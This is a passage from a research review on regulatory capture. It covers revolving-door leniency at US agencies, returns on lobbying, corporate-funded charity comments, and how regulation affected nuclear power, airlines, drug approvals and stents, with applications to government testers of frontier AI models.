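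The researchers examined payroll records from 2004 to 2021 and found salaries clustered just below the threshold in 33 agencies. About half the staff in these agencies responded to the incentive, giving up roughly $6,400 a year. These officials had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues before they neared the threshold. The clustering appeared mainly in agencies with broad powers, little supervision by elected politicians and frequent dealings with high-paying industries.

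The SEC provided a useful test because its staff were exempt from the ban until 2013. Once the exemption ended, salaries began to cluster below the threshold. SEC lawyers paid above it now had fewer outside options, and they stepped up enforcement. This suggests that those options had made them more lenient. The change is better evidence of cause than comparing staff who left with staff who stayed, because it does not depend on who eventually got a job.

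Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with clustered salaries issued fewer rules than other agencies, and that their rules cost less to follow. This is weaker evidence of capture, because agencies do different work and a short, cheap rule may be a good one.

### Staff who come from industry

Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, studied more than 250 SEC accountants who check companies' financial statements. Most had worked for one of the four big accounting firms, which audit most listed companies. The researchers examined more than 19,000 reviews to see what happened when an accountant's former employer had audited the company under review.

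They measured missed errors using statements that a company later had to correct, so there was an error to find. Review teams that included someone with a tie to the auditor were about 30% less likely to catch it. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, which describes the version accepted for publication, reports a wider gap: teams with a tie caught 16% to 19% of errors, compared with 32% for teams without one.

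The quid pro quo hypothesis doesn't explain this well, because the accountants were reviewing a former employer's client and had no evident financial stake in the outcome. Toynbee suspects that the leniency is unconscious, which would make it an example of what Kwak calls cultural capture. The leniency was strongest in the first three to five years and then faded. In *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Toynbee attributes this to old professional identities weakening as people gain experience as regulators.

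Ex-industry staff may do better where they have no ties, so the finding does not mean that they are worse at the job overall. It also may not hold for other work. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. Older research on the Federal Communications Commission is divided. One study found that hiring from the broadcasting industry was associated with decisions favourable to broadcasters, while a later one found that commissioners' backgrounds explained little of how they voted.

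### What connections are worth

Former officials sell both knowledge and access, and it is hard to tell how much clients pay for each. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist still knows how Congress works but has lost a contact. The revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24%, as Miller and Curry report, and they became less likely to remain lobbyists. This suggests that a substantial part of what clients paid for, though not most of it, depended on the senator being in office.

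Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tested whether lobbyists specialise in subjects or follow particular politicians. They found that when politicians move to a new committee, the lobbyists connected to them tend to take up that committee's issues. Lobbyists with expertise earned more than those without it, but connections brought a larger premium. Both studies measure what clients will pay for access, not whether access changed a law.

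Government contracts give more direct evidence of what former officials obtain for the firms that hire them. Emery and Faccio found that after a firm hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by 74% to 87%. Hiring people who had left longer ago had no such effect, so the benefit came from recent knowledge or contacts.

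They found only limited evidence that officials had steered contracts to a firm before joining it. However, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate contracts after hiring an official, and the price increases they obtained were 24% larger. This happened mainly with simpler contracts, so unexpected complications are unlikely to be the reason. Even if firms hired the officials for their knowledge, the government bore the cost through higher contract prices.

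### When leniency appears, and whether AI testers fit

Leniency seems most likely when one person has a lot of discretion and others find the decision hard to check. Patent examiners fit this description well. Their supervisors formally review their work but have too little time and too much incentive to keep cases moving, so approval is mostly a "rubber stamp". Prosecutors who decline to charge a company also leave little for outsiders to examine. By contrast, an SEC lawyer who wins heavy damages in open litigation shows skill to any law firm that is watching.

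Officials are probably also more likely to favour firms when they can tell who their likely employers are. A patent examiner sees the law firm's name on the cover sheet, and a credit analyst knows which bank they are rating. If an official might work for any of a thousand firms, a favour to one of them does little for the official's job prospects, and a general reputation for competence helps more. This condition has less direct support than the other two, because none of these studies compared industries with few employers to industries with many.

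People who test AI models for a government body such as CAISI partly meet these conditions. A tester has to decide which dangerous abilities to look for, how hard to try to draw them out, and whether a borderline result deserves a warning. These decisions leave room for leniency, though less where a team shares them or a standard test produces the same score whoever runs it. Outsiders cannot easily repeat a test on an unreleased model. They may find what the testers missed after release, much as a corrected financial statement exposes a poor review, but by then the harm may have happened. A missed fault would not prove favouritism, since honest testers also miss faults.

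The condition about employers fits best. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, almost every advanced model a tester examines belongs to a possible future employer. Testers who came from one of these companies may also be assessing former colleagues' work. If Kubic and colleagues' result also applies to AI testers, that could make them less likely to find faults even if they never intend to go back.

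On the other hand, AI developers employ people to find faults in their models, so a tester who uncovers a serious danger may impress all of them, as the SEC lawyers seem to have impressed law firms. This is more likely if the testing body publishes its findings in enough detail for other developers to judge the work. If a report is confidential and delays a launch, the only developer that sees the tester's skill is the one whose launch was delayed, and it is likely to be annoyed.

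CAISI's testers can also do less for a firm than a patent examiner can. Under the voluntary scheme of June 2026 they cannot refuse a licence, so they would favour a firm by writing a milder report or skipping a test. A mild report could still be valuable to the firm if customers or politicians relied on it. The temptation to favour firms would grow if testers gained the power to block a release.

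Favouritism among AI testers would be hard to detect with the patent study's method. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's treatment of likely employers with the same examiner's treatment of other firms, but there are hardly any other firms at the frontier of AI. A tester who was equally lenient with all the large developers would show no favouritism by that measure. The study also used about a million decisions, while frontier developers release far too few models to distinguish a gap of nine percentage points from chance.

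## Whether lobbying and political money change what agencies do

A company can influence an agency without hiring its staff. It can lobby the politicians who control the agency, argue with its officials, fund research that they will read, or take the agency to court. Studies disagree about what companies gain from this spending, partly because they examine different forms of influence and measure success differently.

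### How firms reach an agency

Firms can first influence what an agency does when Congress writes the statute. An agency can do only what Congress has authorised, so a firm that gets a clause removed from a bill never has to contest it with the regulator. Lobbyists help legislators write bills, as Kang (2015) notes in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*.

Congress also controls the agency's budget. A firm that cannot change the law can ask legislators to pay for fewer inspectors or to forbid spending on a particular rule. The president nominates the heads of most federal agencies and the Senate confirms them, so firms can also back a sympathetic candidate or try to block a hostile one.

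The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a draft and invite comments before making a rule, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency publishes a discussion of the comments with the final rule.

Firms also meet privately with officials at the White House budget office, which reviews many rules before agencies issue them. This review gives lobbyists another chance to change the text. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through it. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

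A firm that dislikes the final rule can challenge it in court, where its earlier comments are part of the record. American banks tried for decades to stop the expansion of credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members. According to *Does Money Buy Power?* by Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), the banks made headway only in the courts, and those rulings just sent the dispute back to Congress. The credit unions had a regulator whose main job was to keep them financially healthy, and this mattered more than the banks' money.

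Funding research is the slowest way for companies to influence agencies. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) reproduce part of a leaked 1994 budget in which the oil company Mobil's charitable foundation listed what Mobil would gain from its grants. One grant went to a Harvard centre that Mobil credited with influencing clean-air legislation. Another went to a marine research station because the findings of a scientist there were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities". Mobil may have picked researchers who already agreed with it, but officials who read their work would not necessarily have known that Mobil had helped to pay for it.

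### A return of 22,000%

The most striking estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz compared the tax that companies saved with what they had spent lobbying for the change, and found a return of more than $220 for every dollar, or 22,000%. A newspaper report copied in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009) puts the totals at $283 million spent by 93 large companies and more than $62 billion saved. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained over $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

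This calculation attributes the whole saving to lobbying. If the tax break already had a 90% chance of passing, lobbying could have raised that chance by at most ten percentage points. That increase would be worth 10% of $62 billion, or $6.2 billion, which is about $22 for each dollar spent. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, call the evidence for very high returns "largely descriptive". Mazza himself told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because researchers can seldom measure what lobbying brings in. The case also concerns a tax law written by Congress, so it shows little about how agencies behave.

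### Why firms do not spend more

If lobbying reliably returned $220 for each dollar spent, companies should spend far more on it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle about campaign contributions in 1972. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) argues that most contributions are a way of taking part in politics, not attempts to buy policy. Individuals give most of the money, and contributions have not grown as a share of the economy in over a century.

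Only one in four of the earlier studies that Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. A senator from Texas may take money from oil companies and vote as the companies wish, but most Texas senators would vote that way without the money. After accounting for such differences between legislators and between their voters, the researchers found little relationship between money and votes. Their data predate the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which let companies spend unlimited sums on elections independently of the candidates.

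In the mid-2000s, interest groups spent about $2 billion a year lobbying the federal government, compared with about $500 million in campaign contributions per election cycle. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examined 98 randomly chosen issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington. The random selection matters because studies of famous lobbying battles tend to overstate how often lobbying succeeds. Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and the two sides' resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

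One lobbying campaign that failed sought to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups wanted to end the tax, and nobody organised to defend it. In 2000 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, with two members against. The Senate had other priorities, and supporters tried to pass the repeal through a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next session, the budget surplus was gone.

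Money predicted so little partly because rich and poor groups were often on the same side. Leech and colleagues found that citizens' groups frequently worked with wealthier businesses, so on a typical issue both sides had money. But existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, and an industry that won its privileges decades ago only needs to keep them. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, groups do need money to take part, and the concerns of poor people hardly reach the congressional agenda. The study sampled issues that groups were already lobbying on, so it could not include issues that nobody with money took up.

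### Small chances and large stakes

Lobbying can be profitable even if it almost never changes the outcome. Kang studied 538 energy proposals that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, tracking each one across bills because legislators often move a proposal from a failed bill into a successful one. Congress enacted 45 of them. Kang grouped the main energy lobbies into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and modelled how much each would spend on each proposal. On average, all the lobbying combined changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by only 0.054 percentage points.

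The coal coalition shows why anyone would pay for so little. By Kang's estimates, the average proposal was worth $802 million to it, and it spent $291,588 on each one it lobbied on. Suppose its lobbying moved the odds by that average amount:

expected gain = $802 million × 0.00054 ≈ $433,000

expected profit = $433,000 − $292,000 = $141,000

The coal coalition changes the outcome about once in 1,850 attempts and still earns nearly 50% on its money. It would break even if it succeeded once in 2,750 attempts. Kang's own figure for coal is higher, at 146%, because Kang calculates a return for each proposal and estimates what would have happened if only this coalition had not lobbied. The other three coalitions earned between 137% and 152%.

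The 22,000% return is also much smaller by the same arithmetic. The companies behind the 2004 tax break could have expected to recover the $283 million they spent even if lobbying had raised its chances of passing by just under half a percentage point. If lobbying had raised those chances by one point, the expected return would have been about 120%.

The finding that energy lobbying was profitable follows largely from the model's assumptions. Kang could not observe what a coalition spent on each proposal, so Kang assumed that coalitions kept spending until the last dollar returned exactly one dollar. Kang also assumed that early dollars achieve more than later ones. Together, these assumptions mean that the average dollar must return more than a dollar. The size of the return does depend on the data, and one check on the model's estimates is encouraging. The text of 27 proposals, most of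 them aid for renewable energy, stated how much the government would spend. The average was $736 million, close to the model's $770 million estimate of the value of a typical proposal aimed at renewable firms.

Blocking a proposal seems to be easier than passing one. In Kang's model, a lone opponent spending $3 million could cut a proposal's chances by up to 1.2 percentage points, while a lone supporter could add only 0.05. Kang warns that this gap may disappear if the model takes a different form. However, research on the 2009 US climate bill, described in Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, also found that lobbying was more effective by firms that expected to lose from the bill. If this holds for AI, developers would find it easier to stop a safety law than to obtain one that shuts out their rivals, and any law that did pass would be hard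 to repeal, whoever it favoured.

A ban on lobbying could still make a difference, even though the study found a small effect. The study covers only what happens after a proposal is introduced, and lobbyists may have more influence over what gets introduced.

### What business comments do to a rule

The evidence of business influence is stronger for draft regulations than for votes in Congress, which far more people follow. Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared the final text of more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with almost 1,700 comments on them. Only comments from businesses influenced the rules, and businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

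This fits Wagner's account of information capture, in which companies can swamp officials with technical material. But some comments are useful, such as a warning that a deadline is impossible or that a required part does not exist. Counting the changes that businesses asked for does not distinguish good advice from pressure.

### Charities that echo their donors

Officials may trust a company's advice more if a charity with no obvious stake agrees with it. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar discusses her finding that agencies are especially likely to change a rule when a coalition of different kinds of organisation asks them to. A company therefore has a reason to find unlikely allies.

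Bertrand and colleagues tested whether companies pay for such allies. They collected organisations' comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 and used tax records to identify charities that large companies' foundations had funded. A charity was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money the year before. The wording of its comments was also closer to the company's. Both results hold when the researchers compare the same company and charity in different years, so a long-standing relationship between the two does not explain them.

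Regulators seem to have paid attention. When a group the company had recently funded also commented on a rule, the agency's published discussion was closer to the company's own comment by 16% of a standard deviation. At agencies that usually name commenters, officials also cited the company about a third more often. The researchers measured the discussion rather than the rule itself because legal text is too different from a comment to compare usefully. The company clearly got more attention, but may not have got a better rule.

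A company's donation might buy a charity's support, or it might fund a charity that already agrees with the company and could not otherwise afford to comment. Some donations appear to have bought support. In 2014 a Florida electricity company doubled its donations to the state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, while pressing regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-saving targets. The branch filed comments that copied the company's lobbying material word for word. Regulators cited the comments and cut the targets by 90%. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities.

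Even the more innocent explanation is a problem, because an official who doesn't know about the grant will mistake one interest for two independent opinions. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, 2.5 times what companies give openly through their political action committees each year.

The pattern in *Hall of Mirrors* was stronger in industries dominated by a few firms, and frontier AI is such an industry. AI policymakers also rely heavily on research institutes and non-profits for advice, so an agency writing AI rules would have good reason to ask every commenter where its funding comes from.

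### Lenders that lobbied before the 2008 crisis

In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) compared American mortgage lenders that lobbied heavily on mortgage rules with those that did not. Between 2000 and 2007 the lobbying lenders made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their lending faster and sold loans to investors more quickly. In 2008 more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had grown fastest. Lobbying lenders were also more likely to receive a government bailout, and their shares did unusually well when the government announced it.

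If the lobbying kept rules loose and so allowed the extra lending, corrosive capture sped up the industry and did terrible harm. That explanation would be consistent with the federal decisions that freed lenders from state mortgage laws. But a lender that already planned to take more risks had more to lose from strict rules, so it had more reason to lobby. Loose rules would also have helped lenders that never lobbied, so comparing them with lenders that did cannot show how much lobbying changed the rules for everyone.

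### Firms choose when to lobby

In Kang's data, Congress enacted 23% of the proposals that all four energy coalitions lobbied on and less than 1% of the rest, probably because lobbyists concentrate on proposals that have a real chance of passing. Treating the 22-point gap as the effect of lobbying would overstate that effect about 400 times, compared with the model's estimate.

The bias can also make lobbying look less effective than it is. A firm may lobby hardest when it expects to lose, so its lobbying can look useless even if it prevented something worse. Bertrand and colleagues compared the same company and charity over time, which controls for permanent differences between firms but not for whatever made a company care about a particular rule in a particular year. That interest may also have led the company to phone officials or offer better evidence.

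A sudden change in the law gives a cleaner test because firms did not choose it. Congress tightened the rules on lobbyists in 2007, and *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most?* finds that shares in firms that lobbied fell 0.7% relative to expectations over three days and 1.4% over 21 days. Investors evidently believed that lobbying was worth something to these firms. Share prices don't show whether investors were right, or whether the value came from changing policy or from hearing about it early.

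### Connected firms that stop innovating

Political influence could speed up an industry if firms spent the resulting profits on better products, but evidence from Italy suggests that they often do not. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) combined records of Italian firms, workers, patents and local politicians from 1993 to 2014 to identify which firms employed politicians. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to employ them, and much less likely to innovate.

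Politically connected firms survived longer and grew faster in jobs and revenue, but not in productivity. To check whether successful firms were simply attracting politicians, Akcigit and colleagues looked at close local elections, where chance largely decides whether a firm's politician ends up on the winning side, and found the same result.

In their model, a political connection does some good at first because it helps a firm get past red tape and expand. It does harm later, when a newcomer with a better product has to compete against a rival that faces fewer obstacles. Industries with more connected firms did have less healthy turnover among firms, though firms in a stagnant industry may also have more reason to seek political help.

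The Italian pattern counts against the idea that protected AI companies would put their extra profits into research. However, an Italian firm with a town councillor on its staff is very different from a frontier AI developer, and the leading AI companies still compete hard with one another. The pattern would be a better guide to AI if protection became strong enough for the leading companies to stop worrying about being overtaken.

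## Whether regulated industries grew faster or slower

Several industries have moved from light to heavy regulation, or back again, so researchers can study whether their growth sped up or slowed down. They can't observe how an industry would otherwise have grown, so they need a comparison, such as the same industry before the law, the same industry in another country, or similar firms that the law did not cover. Some of the best-known cases have no good comparison.

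### Nuclear power under a promoter

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and also to keep the plants safe. Until then the government had owned and controlled the technology.

Companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because one accident could ruin them. The AEC issued construction permits for several private plants in 1956, but their suppliers were threatening to pull out unless Congress dealt with the insurance problem. EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* slightly overstates the effect when it says that fear of the cost prevented any company from building a plant.

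Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Plant owners had to buy the private insurance then available, about $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Accident victims could not recover more than that total. According to the Department of Energy (2021), the law was meant to guarantee compensation for the public and to limit liability so that the industry would grow. Chet Holifield, the only member of the congressional atomic energy committee who dissented in 1956, called it an uneconomic subsidy, but he later chaired the committee and defended the law.

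The owners have since taken over the government's share. After an accident, every reactor owner would have to contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor, and the industry's total liability is capped at about $16.3 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Critics still see a subsidy, because a very bad accident could cost more than the cap. Supporters reply that the system would pay victims faster and more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

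The liability cap probably sped up the growth of nuclear power, because it removed an obstacle that companies could not remove themselves. But it did not cause a boom on its own. Orders rose sharply only in the mid-1960s, when General Electric and Westinghouse began selling complete plants at a fixed price and lost heavily on them. Utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Both manufacturers had learned to build reactors partly through the government's naval programme, so public research money also helped.

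### What happened after the split

By the early 1970s many critics thought the Atomic Energy Commission was too keen on reactors to judge them impartially. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry. Orders then collapsed, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

The trouble started before the split. Construction costs were already rising in the late 1960s. In 1971 a court ruled that the AEC had to study the environmental effects of new plants properly, and licensing stopped for about a year and a half. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for. High interest rates also made any plant that took ten years to build very expensive, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

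Safety rules added to the cost. The NRC often changed its requirements while a plant was under construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so builders had to tear out finished work and redo it. How much of the increase this explains is still disputed. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who analyzed the costs of American plants found that most of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision on site. Some of that work existed only because of safety rules, and some resulted from poor management and the American habit of designing nearly every plant from scratch.

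South Korea is the usual comparison for American nuclear power because its costs fell as it built more reactors. It also had a safety regulator, but one state-owned utility ordered the same design repeatedly, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation. The safest conclusion is that changing rules appreciably slowed American nuclear power in a decade when it would have slowed anyway.

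### Putting promotion back

The United States has recently been returning some of the AEC's promotional role to the NRC. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise its rules wholesale and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as an instruction to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

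The rules have followed quickly. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal on licensing in July. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies rely on earlier approval of a design by the energy or defence departments. Under the president's order, reviewers of such a design should look only at risks those departments have not already addressed. Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the one already tested.

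In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts, which will focus on safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The agency says this will help it meet the president's deadlines while keeping independent review (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

None of this has had time to affect electricity output. When it does, the effect will be hard to separate from the effects of rising demand and federal money for new reactors. Drug regulation offers some evidence on how deadlines affect an agency's decisions.

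### Airlines that asked for rules

In the mid-1920s almost anyone in the United States could sell rides in almost any aircraft. Crashes were common and most people would not fly. Aviation businesses wanted federal regulation because they thought the public would never trust them without it. They got the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the Commerce Department licensed pilots, certified aircraft and lit the main air routes at night. The Act also required the department to foster air commerce, so the department had a dual mandate as well.

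American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929. Trust in the new licences may have helped, but so did government air-mail contracts, larger aircraft and the craze for flying that followed Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic crossing in 1927. No comparable country had the mail contracts and the craze without the licences.

The Civil Aeronautics Board is a better test because it controlled fares and shut out new carriers on routes between states but had no power over flights within a single state. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California, and later Southwest in Texas, charged roughly half what the Board's airlines charged for interstate trips of similar length.

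The established airlines objected that California had good weather and unusually busy routes, which probably explains part of the gap. But interstate fares also fell after Congress opened the market in 1978. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that by 1993 fares were about 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation.

The Civil Aeronautics Board almost certainly held air traffic below what it could have been by keeping fares high, since lower fares bring more passengers. Traffic still grew faster before deregulation than after it. Passenger numbers rose from about 58 million in 1960 to 275 million in 1978, or 9% a year, and then to about 465 million in 1990, or 4.5% a year. This doesn't show that deregulation slowed growth, because jets and rising incomes had driven the earlier increase, and a young industry usually grows faster than a mature one.

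The Board may still have sped up the adoption of better aircraft. It kept new airlines out, but the existing ones still competed with each other. They could not compete on price, so they spent some of their protected revenue on newer jets and ran more frequent flights, often half empty. This is the most favourable precedent for the idea that sheltered firms will spend their rents on progress, although passengers paid for it in their fares and had no cheaper option.

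### Fewer new medicines after 1962

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new medicine was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object. Amendments that year also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the agency control over clinical testing. Drug companies had fought the law, so it is a fairly clear example of a burden that an industry did not want.

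Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies had introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, N\*, which depends on how much people spend on doctors and how many prescriptions they fill. If N drugs already exist, the number introduced in a year is

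n = k(N\* − N)

where k is the share of the gap that companies close each year. Peltzman's estimate of k was about 0.67. If companies wanted 700 drugs on the market and had 640, for example, they would introduce about 40 that year.

Peltzman fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962 and then used it to predict the number of new drugs in the years after the amendments. It predicted 41 a year, about 25 more than the actual number, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

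Fifteen annual observations are weak support for that conclusion. Introductions had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes this drop to changes in demand and predicts a recovery, which never came. If the easy discoveries were running out, introductions might not have recovered under the old law either.

In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it introduced 48% fewer. American introductions therefore fell by 54% relative to Britain's, compared with the 66% fall that Peltzman's model implies for the same years. The comparison is imperfect because Britain also began reviewing drugs for safety in the 1960s, and British companies that sold in America may have dropped some drugs because of the American law. Still, two different methods suggest that the law cut the number of new drugs by half or more.

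Peltzman argued that patients lost far more from the absence of good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones. He estimated the net loss as equal to a tax of 5% to 10% on everything they spent on drugs. This answered the objection that having fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones did not work. A former medical director of a drug company had told Congress that the industry marketed many of its failures. Peltzman's estimate excludes the law's effect on safety, which he dealt with separately.

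After the FDA eased the way for generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, estimates that the change also discouraged innovation, because inventors expected to face cheap copies sooner, though consumers still gained overall. A rule change can therefore speed up production of existing products while slowing the development of new ones.

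### Approval as a source of trust

Peltzman saw that the law might have had the opposite effect. In a footnote, he suggested that if many useless drugs were on sale, buyers would value an independent check, and demand for new drugs might rise by more than the cost of the testing. Private firms would struggle to sell this check, because consumers could learn the result without paying and would not fully trust a certificate that the manufacturer had bought. Peltzman found no sign in his data that this had raised the number of new drugs, but he could not tell from the data whether patients and doctors trusted the remaining ones more.

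*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models this idea mathematically. A firm has a product of uncertain quality and can run experiments before applying for approval. A regulator with a slightly higher standard than the firm's can block the product's sale.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, everyone's best guess is that a treatment helps 40% of patients, and this guess carries as much weight as ten past cases, four of them successes. The firm would sell the treatment now, but the regulator wants an expected success rate of at least 41%, so the firm has to test. If the next patient recovers, the estimate rises to 5 out of 11, or 45%, and the regulator approves the treatment. If the patient does not recover, the estimate falls to 4 out of 11, or 36%, and the firm must either test again or give up.

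The regulator and the firm disagreed by only one percentage point, but that was enough to produce information that would not otherwise have existed. Doctors then choose among products that have all been tested, so each choice is less risky. In the full model, people therefore use more of the product and switch more readily to better versions, even if approval hardly improves average quality. The model has only one firm and leaves out many of the costs of regulation. It also uses no data, so it shows that trust could expand a market but not whether it has.

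Grennan and Town (2020) tested the idea in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* using coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. Europe and the United States both require evidence that a stent is safe, but only the FDA requires proof that it is effective, usually from a large clinical trial. So manufacturers tend to launch in Europe first, and some then begin an American trial while European doctors are using the stent.

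Between 2004 and 2013, European doctors' use of stents in American trials rose and became steadier as the trials went on, while their use of other stents did neither. This is the pattern we would expect if trials create trust. The stents that entered trials were better on average from the start, but doctors were about equally unsure of both groups when the stents arrived, so the growing confidence probably came from the trials.

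The same study shows what the trust cost:

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to a doctor, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both places | 10 months later | 10 months earlier |
| Stents with a published clinical trial | 85% of approved stents | 20% of those sold only in Europe |
| Average patients in a published trial | 1,313 | 280 |

The extra patients add about nine months to a trial. That costs more than $14 million for each stent, at the industry's estimate of $1.6 million a month.

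Grennan and Town calculated that the American requirements were close to the best balance between information and delay, and that Europe would gain from trials at least 16 months longer. They also estimated that the European market would shrink significantly without any testing. Approval requirements therefore enlarged the stent market but delayed its newest products.

This result should apply best to other products whose buyers are experts who read trial results. It may also depend on how hard it is to judge a product by using it. Grennan and Town found that European hospitals learned almost nothing about a stent's quality from using it, because nobody systematically linked stents to what later happened to patients. Buyers have less need for an official test when a product's faults show up quickly in use.

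### Paying the regulator to hurry

From 1980 to 1992 the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review a new drug, according to Olson (2002). AIDS activists and drug companies complained, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies would pay a fee for each application, and the agency would use the money to hire reviewers and meet deadlines.

Cantor (1997) reported in *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* that, five years after the act, reviews were a third shorter and the number of approvals had risen by a third. Cutting Olson's average by a third would shorten it by ten months. This was an acceleration, at least for the drugs already awaiting review.

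Faster reviews at an agency that depends on fees from the companies it regulates aren't necessarily a sign of capture. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 new drug applications to the FDA from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of funding mattered much more than its source, so Congress could probably have sped up reviews just as much with tax money.

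The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. The FDA had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing fee revenue that paid for its staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions began to pile up just before the deadline, which they had not done before the law. Among urgent drugs still under review, which had a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth.

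Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline also had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new warning of the most serious kind and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that staff cut short final discussions of labels and warnings.

These ratios are based on few drugs. An earlier version of the research, which Carpenter corrected after the FDA found mistakes in it, compared 88 drugs approved near a deadline with 226 others. Severe safety problems followed in 15% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result substantially.

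*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reports clear errors in the 2012 data. After correcting them and adding factors the original study left out, it found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the earlier study, so the agency's critics and defenders can each cite a result that supports their view. The bunching of approvals is well established, and the harm from it is plausible but unproven.

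Even if the harm is real, faster review could have been worthwhile, because patients got good drugs sooner. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* proposes weighing the harm against this benefit. The NRC's new 18-month limit will raise the same question, but a reactor is much harder to withdraw than a drug.

### Apps and websites after the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It required companies to get people's permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let them see, correct and erase it. Every developer had to bear the cost of complying, although the regulation wasn't designed to control who could enter the market.

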